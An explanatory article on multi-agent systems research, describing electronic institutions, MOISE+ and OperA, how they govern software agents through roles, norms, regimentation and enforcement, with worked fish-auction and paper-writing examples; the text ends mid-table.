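# Agent organizations and electronic institutions: governing populations of autonomous agents through roles and rules

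## What are agent organizations and electronic institutions, and why were they proposed?

Agent organizations and electronic institutions are designs for governing a population of software agents through explicit roles and rules defined outside the agents. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies many interacting programs, have worked on them since the late 1990s. The three best-known frameworks are electronic institutions, from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) near Barcelona; MOISE, from Saint-Étienne and São Paulo; and OperA, from Utrecht.

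The designs address a problem that arises when agents have different owners. Suppose a fish market lets programs bid in its auctions over the internet. Each buyer writes or buys its own program and has good reason to keep its bidding strategy secret. The market's operator cannot read or change these programs, and new ones may connect at any time. The operator still needs bids to be binding, the winner to pay and the fish to go to whoever paid.

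When one team builds all the agents, it can settle such matters in their code. Noriega points out in *Fencing the Open Fields* (2006) that this stops working once unknown agents may join, or once the agents' independence can have undesirable effects on the whole system. Designers may then need ways to regulate agents like those people use among themselves. Noriega gives the example of buying apples at a market stall, which relies on shared conventions about bargaining, payment and handing over the goods.

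The economist Douglass North explained why people need such conventions. He argued that self-interested players usually find it worthwhile to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, know how the others have behaved in the past and are few in number. When these conditions are reversed, cooperation is hard to sustain. North was writing about human economies, but an online market of programs owned by strangers can easily have many participants who deal with each other only once and lack information about each other's past behavior.

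### Agents, roles and norms

An agent, in this literature, is a program that acts on someone's behalf. IFAAMAS, the foundation behind the field's main conference, describes agents in its *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026) as software that perceives its environment, makes decisions and collaborates with others. A language-model agent uses a large language model to make its decisions. The frameworks are older than such agents, but they assume very little about how a participant works internally. In *Communicating Open Systems* (2012), d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues let each agent decide when to speak, what to say, which activities to join and which role to adopt. Under that approach, a language model can replace a hand-written program without any change to the definitions.

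An open multi-agent system lets independently built agents enter and leave, and its designers cannot see or control the agents' internals. Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues add in *Modeling Agent Institutions* that the people running such a system do not know the agents' individual goals, and that the agents may not comply with its conventions. A designer who assumes that agents will comply is therefore solving an easier problem.

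A role, such as buyer or auctioneer, is a position that an agent takes on, together with the actions, duties and permissions that belong to that position. Designers of open systems write rules for roles rather than for particular agents because they do not know which agents will join. Any program that takes on the role of buyer also takes on the buyer's duties, whoever wrote the program.

A norm is an explicit rule about what an agent in a role must, may or must not do, often with a consequence for violation. For example, a buyer who wins an auction must pay. *A Formal Road from Institutional Norms to Organizational Structures* (Grossi, Dignum and Meyer, 2007) treats a role as nothing more than a set of norms. Some set out how an agent takes up the role, for example by sending a valid credit card number to the system. Others set out how the agent gives it up, and the rest set out the agent's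 obligations and entitlements while holding it.

### Institution and organization

Following North, d'Inverno and colleagues treat an institution as the rules of the game within which agents interact. These rules are the formal or informal constraints that people devise to shape their dealings, including what is forbidden, what is permitted and which sanctions follow a breach. Their example is Robert's Rules of Order, the American manual of parliamentary procedure, which any assembly can use and which has no members, budget or aims.

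An organization is a set of roles, groups and shared goals through which agents pursue a collective purpose. According to Fornara and colleagues, an institution is about what can be done, while an organization is about who does it. In the fish market, the bidding rules are the institution. The company that runs the auction hall, with its staff, customers and accounts, is an organization, and it could go bankrupt without any change to the bidding rules.

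In practice, the terms "organization" and "institution" overlap, and different papers use them for the same thing. One cause is that social scientists define the terms differently. As Fornara and colleagues recount, North and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom separate the conventions from the bodies that put them into practice, whereas Herbert Simon counts organizations themselves as institutions. In everyday speech, people also call a university an institution. Noriega acknowledges this "abuse of language" but still uses "electronic institution" for both a set of conventions and the software that implements them. The distinction is even harder to maintain in software, because the system that holds the rules usually also handles the real transactions, and a particular firm runs it. Organizations also have rules of their own, such as internal procedures, so even a careful author cannot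 classify a whole system as only one or the other.

Grossi and colleagues made the relation between institutions and organizational structures precise. They write an institution as a set of logical statements, including statements about what counts as what, such as that sending a certain message counts as making a bid. They write an organizational structure as a graph whose points are roles and whose links state that one role can, or ought to, do something towards another. A designer can work out the graph from an institution and a description of which actions its software can carry out. The designer can't work out the institution from the graph, because the graph may show that buyers can bid to sellers but not which message counts as a bid. On this account, the special contribution of an institution is to link physical or technical events to their official meaning.

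The frameworks' names reflect what their creators emphasized. The Barcelona group started from the rules of interaction and used the term "institutions", while MOISE and OperA started from collective goals and were described as "organizations". The division is loose. For example, Fornara and colleagues list a descendant of OperA among the proposals that share the principles of agent institutions.

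### From designing agents to designing the society around them

Much research on agents has concentrated on the control architecture by which a single agent turns what it perceives into action. This offers little to the operator of an open system, where other people design the agents. D'Inverno and colleagues describe a growing interest in having the designer specify the organization first, as an object in its own right, and let agents fit themselves into it.

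The idea is credited to pioneers in distributed artificial intelligence, the older name for work on groups of problem-solving programs. Les Gasser argued that the field needed social foundations and could not build everything up from the individual reasoner. In 1987 H. Edward Pattison, Daniel Corkill and Victor Lesser proposed describing an organizational structure separately from the programs that would fill it. Agents in these early systems mostly had a common designer and a common task, so the structure served mainly to divide the work. In open systems, the structure also had to protect the participants from each other.

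Noriega lists what an institution must provide for that purpose. Its conventions must be in a form that participants can consult and appeal to, and must stay stable so that nobody has to redesign an agent for every visit. Participants must be able to rely on commitments, it must be possible to assign blame when something goes wrong, and somebody has to check who comes in. The effort is worthwhile where people repeatedly make the same kind of commitment under the same conditions, because they can then stop negotiating about procedure and think about their decisions.

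Compranet, the online procurement system of the Mexican federal government, is one of Noriega's examples, and it shows that the idea does not depend on clever agents. The government began introducing the system in 1996, and the law requires federal ministries and agencies to buy through it. Every purchase follows essentially the same protocol. Suppliers may ask for clarification, and all of them see the answers. Bids stay secret until the award. The software enforces the deadlines and stores copies of the documents for appeals and audits. Suppliers still decide what to offer and at what price.

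### Regimentation and enforcement

Rules external to the agents can be applied through regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation makes violations impossible by blocking the actions that would cause them, while enforcement detects violations after they occur and responds, for example with a sanction.

An underground railway can either regiment or enforce the norm that passengers must hold a valid ticket. It can regiment the norm with gates that open only for a valid ticket, or enforce it by sending inspectors through the trains to fine anyone who has not paid. With inspectors alone, some passengers will travel free, and the railway relies on the fine to keep their number down. Gates need no fines, but they work only because every passenger has to go through them, and they don't affect how people behave on the train.

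Grossi and colleagues give the distinction a formal version with the duty to pay after winning a bid. In the simplified notation of dynamic logic, a logic of actions and their results, their norm comes to this:

Buyer(i) ∧ Seller(j) ∧ Won(i, b) → [¬Pay(i, b)] Violation(i)

The left side describes a situation in which agent i has the role of buyer, agent j has the role of seller, and i has won with bid b. The right side states that every step other than paying leads to a state that the institution classifies as a violation by i. The formula classifies such a step as a violation but doesn't prevent i from taking it, so a designer still has to add some way of detecting the violation and responding to it.

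To regiment the same norm, the designer leaves the norm unchanged and changes the infrastructure, meaning the specification of which actions the software can carry out. After a win, the agent can only make a bank transfer or a credit card payment, both of which count as paying. The agent can no longer reach a violation state, which is how Grossi and colleagues define regimentation.

The right method depends on the setting. Fornara and colleagues suggest that electronic markets may need full regimentation, while conflict resolution may not. Enforcement requires someone who can observe the action and someone with the authority to respond. The response may be an immediate penalty or a loss of reputation, but a bad reputation deters little if other agents ignore it.

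### The three frameworks in time

The Barcelona line of research began with Spanish wholesale fish markets, which auction the catch under strict conventions. Noriega's doctoral thesis at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, *Agent Mediated Auctions* (1997), supervised by Ramon López de Mántaras and Carles Sierra, used these markets as the model for trading by software agents. The group also had a working auction house called Fishmarket, with a version in Java. In *Trading Agents in Auction-based Tournaments*, Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar extended the Java version into a test environment where human and software traders of any design compete under standard market conditions.

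Researchers soon extended the approach from one market to institutions in general. *Auctions and Multi-agent Systems* (Noriega and Sierra, 1999) described the auction house as a virtual institution and showed how to define others on the same principles. Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar and Marc Esteva developed the general model and its software tools in the years that followed. Work on fish markets also continued. A later project, MASFIT, connected buying agents to real fish auctions in several ports at once, and by 2006 users were trying out a working system.

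Mahdi Hannoun, Olivier Boissier, Jaime Simão Sichman and Claudette Sayettat introduced MOISE in 2000. Jomi Fred Hübner, Sichman and Boissier published the revised model, MOISE+, in 2002. MOISE+ describes an organization through its roles, groups, collective goals, and the norms that tie roles to goals. OperA was developed in Utrecht between 2002 and 2004, when Virginia Dignum completed the dissertation that describes it. OperA specifies what an interaction should achieve and leaves agents more freedom to decide how to achieve it. Researchers later combined it with HARMONIA, a framework from Javier Vázquez-Salceda's dissertation, to form the OMNI model.

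All of this happened within about seven years, in groups that knew each other's work. They soon had a common meeting place.

### The COIN and COINE workshops

In July 2005, the annual conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems (AAMAS) hosted two related workshops in Utrecht. IFMAS's *Agents, Norms and Institutions for Regulated Multiagent Systems*, the announcement for the ANIREM workshop, presents norms and artificial institutions as a flexible way to constrain behaviour in open systems. APICe's *OOOP 2005*, the call for papers for the workshop "From Organizations to Organization Oriented Programming" (OOOP), describes a tension between structure that a designer imposes from outside and the agents' autonomous behaviour, and sets aside a special track for it.

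The two workshops merged to form COIN, for coordination, organizations, institutions and norms. In its first year, COIN held a separate meeting on each of the older workshops' subjects. The first, on norms, took place in Hakodate, Japan, on 9 May 2006. The second, on organizations, took place later that year at the European conference on artificial intelligence in Riva del Garda, Italy. The 2006 volume had editors from all three framework groups, including Noriega, Boissier and Dignum.

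The workshop is now called COINE, and its series page lists 29 editions from 2006 to 2025. Eighteen were held with AAMAS and the other eleven with various conferences in Europe, North and South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Most years up to 2016 had two editions, 2009 had three, and 2018 and 2019 had none.

The series returned in 2020 with an E for ethics added to its name. The full title also gained the words "for Governance of Multi-Agent Systems", because the organizers saw governance as the shared aim of the separate lines of research. The 2021 COINE announcement, *International Workshop on Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, Norms and Ethics*, calls ethics an explicit focus and invites researchers on ethical governance from outside the workshop's usual audience. The workshop kept all its older subjects.

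The thirtieth edition met in Paphos, Cyprus, on 25 May 2026. COINE's *Call for Papers* for that meeting invited work on how the workshop's subjects relate to large language models, and several accepted papers deal with these models.

Springer publishes revised papers from the workshops as books in its Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence series. According to COINE's list of the books, the first volume, from 2006, originated with ANIREM and OOOP. The eighteenth, *Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, Norms, and Ethics for Governance of Multi-Agent Systems XVIII* (2026), contains papers from the 2025 meeting in Detroit.

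COINE is also the name of a small subject area in the main AAMAS conference, with its own submissions and reviewing. The area drew 54 submissions in 2025, 17% of which became full papers, according to IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2025). In 2026, the number of papers under review at the whole conference grew by a third, but COINE drew 53 submissions, 25% of which were accepted as full papers. A new area for generative and agentic AI received 191 submissions in its first year.

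## How does an electronic institution control what agents can do?

An electronic institution controls agents through their messages. Participants can affect each other only by sending messages through the institution's software, and a message takes effect only if the rules allow it at that point. D'Inverno and colleagues compare this with correspondence chess, where a move can arrive by post or email because the message is the move. In an electronic fish market, a buyer's message commits the buyer to a price, and the auctioneer's message that the fish is sold triggers the transfer of money.

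Their model is written in Z, a specification language based on set theory and logic, so that engineers can turn it into working software.

### The parts of the model

The designer first defines a domain language, which lists the concepts participants can talk about, such as fish, price and weight, and the relations between them. Three more languages build on it. The attribute language records facts such as a buyer's credit. The constraint language specifies what must be true before a message can take effect. For example, a new bid in an ascending auction might have to exceed the last one by at least 5 euros. The update language specifies what changes afterwards, such as the winner's credit falling by the amount of the bid.

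The fish market has seven roles: buyer, seller, auctioneer, seller-administrator, buyer-administrator, accountant and supervisor. A role can carry attributes that the institution reads and changes, so the software, rather than the buyer, keeps track of the buyer's credit. A "separation of duties" relation makes some roles mutually exclusive, so an auctioneer cannot also act as a buyer or a seller. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2004), in *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions*, also distinguish internal roles, which only the institution's own staff agents can fill, from external roles. A newcomer is a guest until it has requested specific roles and the institution has checked its credentials.

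The basic unit of interaction is the utterance. It has a force, such as "inform" or "commit", a content, a time, a sender, a receiver and the roles of both. The rules contain templates for utterances, with variables in place of particular agents and values. A question mark before a variable means the speaker may fill it in, while an exclamation mark means the value must match one already set. In the auction, a bid has to repeat the box number and price that the auctioneer last announced, so a buyer can't bid for a different box or name a lower price.

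Utterances take place in scenes, which are graphs whose points, called places, are the stages of a conversation. If an utterance's constraints hold, it moves the scene from one place to another, and then the updates take effect. A pause can also move the scene on, which protects the institution from agents that stay silent. For each role, the designer sets how many agents may take part and at which places they may enter and leave.

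Scenes are connected in a network by transitions, which work like waiting rooms. At an "or" transition an agent chooses where to go next, while at an "and" transition agents wait for each other. For example, when the fish market closes, the auctioneer, the accountant and the two administrators must all arrive before any of them can go on to the exit. The paths between scenes can have constraints and updates of their own. An agent may also be in several scenes at once, such as when it bids in two auctions.

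Within these limits, agents choose their own roles, moves and messages. The graph restricts what they can say but does not determine what they will say, so a buyer who never bids breaks no rule.

### A Dutch auction in five places

D'Inverno and colleagues work through a simplified fish auction in which the price falls until someone bids. One auctioneer and up to 100 buyers take part. The scene has five places, and this is how their text describes the moves between them:

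| From | To | What happens | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start auction | Bidding | Auctioneer offers a box at the opening price | None | Bidding opens |
| Bidding | Call price | 200 milliseconds pass without a bid | None | Price falls by one step |
| Call price | Bidding | Auctioneer announces the new price | Price is above the reserve | Bidding reopens |
| Call price | End auction | Auctioneer withdraws the box | Price is at or below the reserve | No sale |
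| Bidding | Bidding | A buyer bids | Credit is less than the price | Bid is discarded |
| Bidding | Winner declaration | A buyer bids | Credit covers the price | Bidding stops |
| Winner declaration | End auction | Auctioneer declares the sale | None stated | Buyer pays; auctioneer's fee is recorded |

Suppose, for example, the opening price is 100, the step is 10, the seller's reserve price is 60 and the fee is 10%. Nobody bids at 100 or 90, so the auctioneer calls 80. A buyer with 75 in credit bids. Since 75 is less than 80, the software discards the bid and the scene stays at the bidding place. After another pause the price drops to 70, which is still above the reserve, and a buyer with 200 in credit bids first. The scene moves to winner declaration. When the auctioneer declares the sale, the winner's credit falls from 200 to 130 and the auctioneer's recorded profit rises by 7.

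If nobody had bid at 70, the next price would have been 60. That is not above the reserve, so the auctioneer would have withdrawn the box.

The institution takes the 70 itself instead of waiting for the buyer to pay. This matters because the software can block a message but cannot make an agent send one. Designers can turn some duties into automatic updates, so that the institution no longer depends on agents to perform them.

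A second rule controls how buyers leave the auction scene. They can leave only once the auction has ended, and they then reach an "or" transition, with one path to the settlements scene, where the accountant has their invoices and goods, and another to the exit. Buyers can take the path to the exit only if their list of purchases is empty. The winner still has a box of fish on the list, so they can only go to the accountant. This requires an update that adds the box to the list when the sale goes through. None of the updates in the published example does this, so a designer who copied the example would have to add one.

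### An error in the published auction

The detailed listing of the auction in the March 2012 preprint contains a more serious slip. The auctioneer's declaration of a sale, labelled Line6, has this constraint:

!current price <= ReservePrice

As printed, the rule lets the auctioneer declare a sale only if the price is at or below the reserve. This contradicts the text, which gives that same condition for withdrawing a box. In the example above, the winning price is 70 and the reserve is 60, so the software would refuse the declaration. The scene would then be stuck, because that declaration is the only move out of winner declaration and nobody can leave before the auction ends. No box could ever be sold, because the opening price and every price the auctioneer calls must be above the reserve.

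The withdrawal rule in the same listing, Line3, has a smaller fault. It requires the price to equal the reserve exactly, but in the text the price may be equal or less. With a reserve of 65, the price in the example would go from 70 to 60, and the auctioneer could neither call 60 nor withdraw the box.

Both slips are easy to correct, and neither affects the general model. But the people who know the model best made them in a short teaching example. A person running an auction hall would notice the absurd rule and ignore it, whereas software that strictly enforces rules will enforce the wrong ones too.

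### Checking an institution before it opens

The Barcelona group built a set of tools called EIDE, the Electronic Institutions Development Environment. Designers draw scenes and the scene network in its graphical editor, ISLANDER, and fill in the details as text. Arcos and colleagues list four kinds of check that ISLANDER makes on the result:

- Every element that the specification refers to is defined somewhere.
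- Agents cannot get stuck in the scene network, and from every scene they can reach the final one.
- Within each scene, every place can be reached from the start, some final place can be reached from every place, and the messages are properly formed.
- Agents can get to the scenes where they have to fulfil their obligations.

The first check would be useful for the published auction, which addresses messages to a "bidder" although the scene defines only a "buyer". The third check would probably miss the fault in Line6, because it follows the arrows of the graph. There is an arrow from winner declaration to the end of the auction, but its condition can never be true.

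Designers can look for faults of that kind by simulation. Another of the tools, SIMDEI, runs the institution with different populations of agents, and designers would soon notice if a test auction never sold any fish. However, simulation only covers the cases that someone thinks to run.

D'Inverno and colleagues show how to check one property by hand. Any role that can enter a scene must later be able to leave it:

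for every role r and every place p in access(r), there is a place q in leaving(r) such that (p, q) ∈ moves*

Here access(r) and leaving(r) are the places where agents in role r may enter and leave, and moves* contains every pair of places that a series of moves connects. In the auction, both roles enter at the start and leave at the end, and a path runs from one to the other. The paper then gives a faulty version that lists leaving places only for the buyer. The auctioneer can enter this scene but has no place to leave it, so the formula is false and the designer has to revise the scene.

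The paper acknowledges that ISLANDER checks only some of the properties in the formal model, and a programmer has to build each new check into the tool. No automatic method can prove that a system designed with the tools is correct with respect to the model. The paper also leaves aside the problem of agents that act in several roles at the same time. For instance, a buyer with credit of 100 might bid 70 in each of two auctions before either has taken the money.

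### Can the norms all be met?

A designer may also want to know whether the institution's norms are compatible with each other and with the scenes. Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues studied this in *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions* (2004). They treat everything agents say during a run of the institution as one long dialogue and distinguish two kinds of norm. An integrity norm forbids a combination of utterances. An obligation requires certain utterances, such as winning a bid, to be followed by others, such as paying.

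Under one definition, an institution is consistent if at least one possible dialogue breaks no integrity norm and leaves no obligation unfulfilled. In general, no procedure is guaranteed to determine whether an institution is consistent, because this amounts to proving theorems in first-order logic. If the designer allows only finite sets of agents, goods, prices and so on, a program can always find the answer, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. Each additional variable with ten possible values can multiply the number of cases by ten.

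Passing this test does not show much on its own, because a dialogue in which nobody wins satisfies a norm that winners must pay. An auction house could therefore count as consistent even if its scenes gave winners no way to pay. The test does detect institutions in which compliance is impossible whatever happens, and agent designers can use the dialogue it produces as an example of how to comply.

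### Running the institution

ISLANDER exports the finished specification as a file, which a program called AMELI runs. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues describe the program as a general-purpose interpreter that can run a fish market or any other institution, depending on the file it loads. AMELI consists of four kinds of agent. One institution manager admits participants and starts new scenes. Each running scene has a scene manager, and each transition has a transition manager that controls movement between scenes. Every participant has its own governor, which is the only part of the system the participant can talk to.

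A buyer's program submits a bid to its governor, which forwards it to the scene manager. The scene manager checks whether the bid is allowed at that point in the scene and meets the constraints. If the bid is valid, the scene manager updates the scene and sends the bid to the recipients' governors, which pass it on. Otherwise, the buyer's governor reports that the action failed and why. In one demonstration, a buyer called BIGWire tried to order 0 units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejected the message because the specification had a constraint against this.

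This is regimentation, since the forbidden bid never reaches the other participants. Obligations need different treatment. Each governor keeps a list of what its agent still has to do, which the agent can ask for at any time. When the agent accepts an offer, a rule adds the duty to pay to the list, along with a second rule that removes the duty once the agent has paid. The governor can't force the agent to pay, but a designer can stop it from leaving until it does, as in the fish market.

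To take part, a program only needs to be able to open a communication channel to its governor. EIDE also includes a tool that generates an agent skeleton from the specification, and the owner completes the skeleton by adding a strategy.

### What people have built

Compranet, the Mexican procurement system, has had the most real use of the systems that Noriega describes. It became fully functional around 2002, six years after its launch, and a purchase through it takes one to three months. However, it is an electronic institution only in a broad sense. No software agents help run it, although some suppliers use them to look for contracts, and its rules leave more room for interpretation than the formal model does.

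MASFIT, the system for remote bidding at Spanish fish auctions, is a much closer match. Its developers specified it in ISLANDER, and AMELI handles the agents' messages. The system had to fit into existing auctions, where the price drops four times a second, and give software buyers the same information and opportunities as the people in the hall. During the 2006 user trials, commercial deployment still depended on whether the system suited the technology supplier's business model.

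MASFIT also shows how much an institution relies on arrangements outside the software. The auction house promises to pay the seller for every box sold. If a buyer defaults, the auction house draws on a credit line or similar guarantee that the buyer had to provide when signing the contract. The credit figure in the software has value only because of that contract.

*Application Domains*, by Padget, Aldewereld and colleagues, describes PeerLearn, an online teaching platform that was then in beta testing with real users. Its developers released a first version within six months, and from September 2015 teachers in the Barcelona area used it to teach courses in English and music. A teacher draws a lesson as a network of scenes, and EIDE runs it. So that people with no technical training could do this, the developers replaced ISLANDER with a simpler editor that leaves out some features, such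 as the ability to be in several scenes at once.

Other systems were further from everyday use. Researchers built mWater, a simulated market in water rights, on a different platform and then again as an electronic institution to compare the two. A framework for running a company's information system as an electronic institution, with a hotel as the example, was still work in progress in 2006. The Barcelona tools have supported working software in different fields, but in these accounts none of it had gone beyond user trials and beta courses.

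### Objections and replies

One objection is that all communication passes through central software, which could become a bottleneck or a single point of failure. AMELI partly addresses this because its managers and governors are separate agents that can run on different machines. The Light Coordination Calculus, which David Robertson, Jarred McGinnis and others developed from the work on electronic institutions, removes the central software by having agents pass the protocol and the state of the conversation to each other along with their messages. McGinnis and Robertson presented it as an alternative that could express the main elements of the Barcelona model. D'Inverno and colleagues agree, and add that the reverse is also true, depending on the architecture.

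They sketch a peer-to-peer institution in which each agent has a plug-in that does the work of the governor and managers. Agents would first find partners, then agree on the rules, and then act under them. In 2012 their framework still lacked the operations needed for these phases. *Infrastructures to engineer open environments as electronic institutions*, by De Jonge, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues, surveys the available software, including a version of AMELI converted to run over a peer-to-peer network.

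One drawback of decentralization is that if the plug-in runs on a participant's own computer, the others need some assurance that its owner hasn't altered it. A central operator can also have advantages. Noriega reports that running Compranet from a single site concentrated the technical and political risks, but made the comptroller's authority over the market clear and helped get the system adopted.

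Critics can also object that the designer fixes the rules in advance, while markets and their participants change. The model allows some adjustment, since the price step and the auctioneer's fee are attributes that can be updated during a run. Adding a scene or changing a protocol is harder. D'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that their framework was not designed for it, although they see nothing in the model to prevent it. Josep Lluís Arcos, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Bruno Rosell worked on "autonomic" electronic institutions, which adapt their own regulations as circumstances change. An operator can also load a new specification into AMELI without reprogramming it, but Padget and colleagues point out that someone then has to decide how a live system should move from the old rules to the new ones. For example, a buyer might have won a box under one set of rules and be due to pay under another.

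The hardest objection to answer is that the approach assumes agents are willing to comply. D'Inverno and colleagues state that the model does not apply to systems whose components are unable or unwilling to follow any regulation, and Arcos and colleagues restrict their claims to participants who accept a common set of conventions. In practice, though, MASFIT requires very little goodwill from the self-interested strangers it is meant to keep in order. It doesn't test whether a buyer's program is truthful or benevolent, and a program achieves nothing by sending forbidden messages.

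The software can't deal with misconduct that doesn't involve a forbidden message. Two buyers could agree by telephone not to bid against each other, and the scene manager would detect only that a buyer hadn't bid, which the rules allow. An agent may also stop responding before it has met its obligations. In these cases, an operator has to rely on enforcement instead.

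## How do MOISE and OperA organize agents around shared goals?

MOISE and OperA start from the agents' common task, such as writing a paper or running a warehouse, and tie roles and norms to its goals. An electronic institution checks its participants' messages but keeps no record of their shared goals. This suits an auction, where buyers and sellers have separate aims, but it is less useful for a common task because rules of conversation don't tell agents how to divide the work.

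### The three specifications of MOISE+

The original MOISE described roles, relations between roles, and groups, but it had no explicit plan for reaching a shared goal. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, by Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, added one in MOISE+. In the paper's example of a soccer team, dividing the players into defenders and attackers rules out a lot of useless behavior, but the players would still have to invent a plan for every attack. A team with only rehearsed plays would have no guidance when none of them fitted. MOISE+ therefore describes the structure and the plans separately, and links them through duties and permissions.

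*Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010) applies the model to agents that write a paper together. The structural specification defines a general role, author, with two sub-roles, editor and writer. The group counts as "well formed" only while it has exactly one editor and between one and five writers.

Links between roles define who may know about, communicate with or have authority over whom. Here the editor has authority over the writers, and all authors may communicate. By default an agent can't hold two roles in a group at once, but the designer can declare roles compatible. In the paper group, editor and writer are compatible, so the editor may also write sections.

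The functional specification breaks the shared goal down into a tree of sub-goals, which MOISE+ calls a scheme. Sub-goals can be pursued in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. When the shared goal is to write a paper, the writers produce a first draft and then a submission version. For the draft, they write a title, an abstract and section titles, in that order. For the submission version, they complete the sections first, and can then work on the conclusion and the references in parallel. In a second scheme, for monitoring, the alternatives are sanctioning an agent and rewarding one.

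The designer then groups the goals into missions. An agent that commits to a mission takes on all the goals in it. The deontic specification, which later versions call normative, states which roles may or must take which missions:

| Mission | Agents needed | Goals and deadlines | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 1 | Title, abstract, section titles and conclusion (1 day each); declaring the paper finished (5 seconds) | Editor may |
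| Collaborator | 1 to 5 | Sections (7 days) | Writers must, within 1 day |
| Bibliography | 1 | References (1 hour) | A writer must, within 1 day |

The editor may take the manager mission but is not obliged to. No goal becomes active until every mission has enough agents, so if the editor declines, nobody has to write anything.

### Following one obligation

In the tutorial, an agent called Jaime is the editor, and Jomi and Olivier are the writers. Once their group becomes responsible for the paper scheme, both writers are obliged to commit to the bibliography mission within a day. *From Organisation Specification to Normative Programming in Multi-Agent Organisations* (Hübner, Boissier and Bordini, 2010) gives each obligation one of four states: active, fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive. Both obligations start as active. When Olivier commits, it fulfills its obligation. The mission now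 has the one agent it needs, so Jomi's obligation becomes inactive.

Olivier's commitment leads to a further duty, under a general rule that applies to every goal. In simplified notation, the rule is:

committed(A, M) ∧ G ∈ M ∧ well_formed(S) ∧ enabled(S, G) → obligation(A, achieved(G), now + D)

An agent must achieve a goal within the time allowed for it once the agent has committed to a mission that includes the goal, the scheme has enough agents, and the goals that must come first are complete. Once the sections are finished, Olivier must therefore complete the references within one hour.

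If Olivier reports the references complete within the hour, the obligation is fulfilled. Otherwise it becomes unfulfilled, and another norm gives Jaime three hours to commit to a mission whose only goal is to sanction the offender. That norm also covers violations by the editor, so Jaime has to sanction itself if it is late with the conclusion.

The draft *Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013) prints the program that the MOISE software generated from this example. In it, Jaime has three hours to accept the job of sanctioning Olivier but a year to carry it out, because the software gives a year to any goal without a deadline. The specification contains a norm for sanctioning writers who don't take on a mission in time, but the printed program omits it, so a writer who ignored the duty to commit would face no response under that program, even though the paper might never get started.

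A more basic limitation is that the infrastructure depends on agents to report their own progress. The tutorial's agents print lines such as "Writing conclusion!" instead of writing a paper, then report the goal as satisfied, and the organization moves on to the next step. MOISE+ can establish that Olivier reported on time that the references were done, but not that they are correct or even exist.

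### How the specification runs

The software translates roles, groups and missions into a simpler language before interpreting them. In that language, a norm can only make an action fail or give someone an obligation. Hübner, Boissier and Bordini illustrate this with a ban on submitting papers of more than 16 pages. The designer can make such submissions fail, which is called regimentation, or oblige the chair to decide whether to accept them. A sanction is also expressed as an obligation, which requires someone else to apply it.

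MOISE+ regiments many of its rules by default. An agent can't commit to a mission that its roles don't permit, leave a mission before completing it, or report a goal that isn't yet due. The designer can choose to enforce some of these rules instead by writing a norm for the case. In the paper-writing example, if too many agents commit to a mission, the software allows it, and the editor has an hour to take on the sanctioning mission.

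Hübner acknowledges that the translation is partial. The generated program omits links, so the editor's authority over the writers has no effect in it. Agents can still read about that authority and decide whether to respect it.

In early versions, an agent called OrgManager kept track of the organization, and other agents sent it messages to adopt roles or commit to missions. The later infrastructure, ORA4MAS, replaces this agent with organizational artifacts, which are shared software objects that agents can observe and operate. Each group and each running scheme has its own artifact, which applies the relevant part of the translated program.

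This infrastructure became part of JaCaMo, which combines three existing systems. *Multi-agent oriented programming with JaCaMo* explains that programmers write the agents in Jason, the organization in MOISE and the shared environment in CArtAgO. A Jason agent perceives a new obligation as an event, and its programmer decides how it responds. In the tutorial's code, which predates the artifacts, an agent accepts an obligatory mission only if that mission is also on its list of desired missions.

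### OperA and the Knowledge Market

OperA leaves more for the agents to settle among themselves. *An Agent-Mediated Approach to the Support of Knowledge Sharing in Organizations* (Dignum, Dignum and Meyer, 2004) describes its use at a large Dutch insurance company. The company had set up a knowledge-sharing database for its non-life insurance experts, but after about a year they hardly used it. A survey found that they preferred to share expertise with people they trusted, on terms agreed for each case. The researchers designed a "Knowledge Market" in which each expert would have a personal agent to find partners and negotiate exchanges.

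An OperA design starts with the organizational model, which sets out what the organization's owners want. It defines roles with objectives, such as a knowledge seeker who wants a partner and a knowledge owner who answers requests. Other roles keep the market running. A gatekeeper admits participants, a matchmaker finds partners, a notary registers agreements and a monitor watches deadlines. Roles depend on each other to meet their objectives, and the designer records these dependencies. For example, the designer draws an arrow from the seeker to the matchmaker for "request partner" and writes a scene for it.

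An OperA scene specifies results and landmarks rather than a full list of permitted messages. In the partner request scene, one seeker and one matchmaker must reach a state where the seeker has received a list of willing partners. Before that, the matchmaker must pass the request to knowledge owners, who must have a chance to answer before a deadline. A norm obliges the owners to answer, but the answer can be no. The agents can choose any sequence of actions that reaches these landmarks in the required order.

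The social model consists of the contracts by which particular agents take on roles. In the example, an expert called Anne joins as a seeker through her agent. Her contract lets her use three of the company's knowledge bases. If the owner allows it, she must publish in one of them whatever she receives. Her partners may publish what she gives them. A simple version of the system would offer every seeker the same contract to accept or reject, while a more advanced one would let agents negotiate.

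The interaction model contains contracts for specific exchanges. For example, Anne promises to send Bob a report on competitors' prices before the next week. Once he has it, Bob must send comments within three days and his new pricing concept for car insurance within a month. If the concept is late, he must tell her. The notary registers the contract and assigns a monitor, which can remind them of deadlines and report a breach. If the contract specifies no sanction, the market's norms apply, and an agent that breaks the contract gets lower priority in later exchanges.

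The researchers built only a small part of this design. Their prototypes, on two existing agent platforms, let two agents exchange knowledge through a matchmaker. Agents paid each other in points, which avoided the negotiated exchanges that had motivated the project. Dignum and colleagues acknowledge that an OperA specification produces a conceptual model, not a working system. They had not yet tested whether agents would help the experts more than ordinary methods of sharing knowledge.

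The OMNI model later extended OperA with a way to derive concrete norms from an organization's general values and statutes. Designers can use OperettA, a later graphical tool, to draw an organizational model and check it for inconsistencies.

### How the frameworks differ

The three frameworks differ most in how much they leave to the agents:

| | Electronic institutions | MOISE+ | OperA |
|---|---|---|---|
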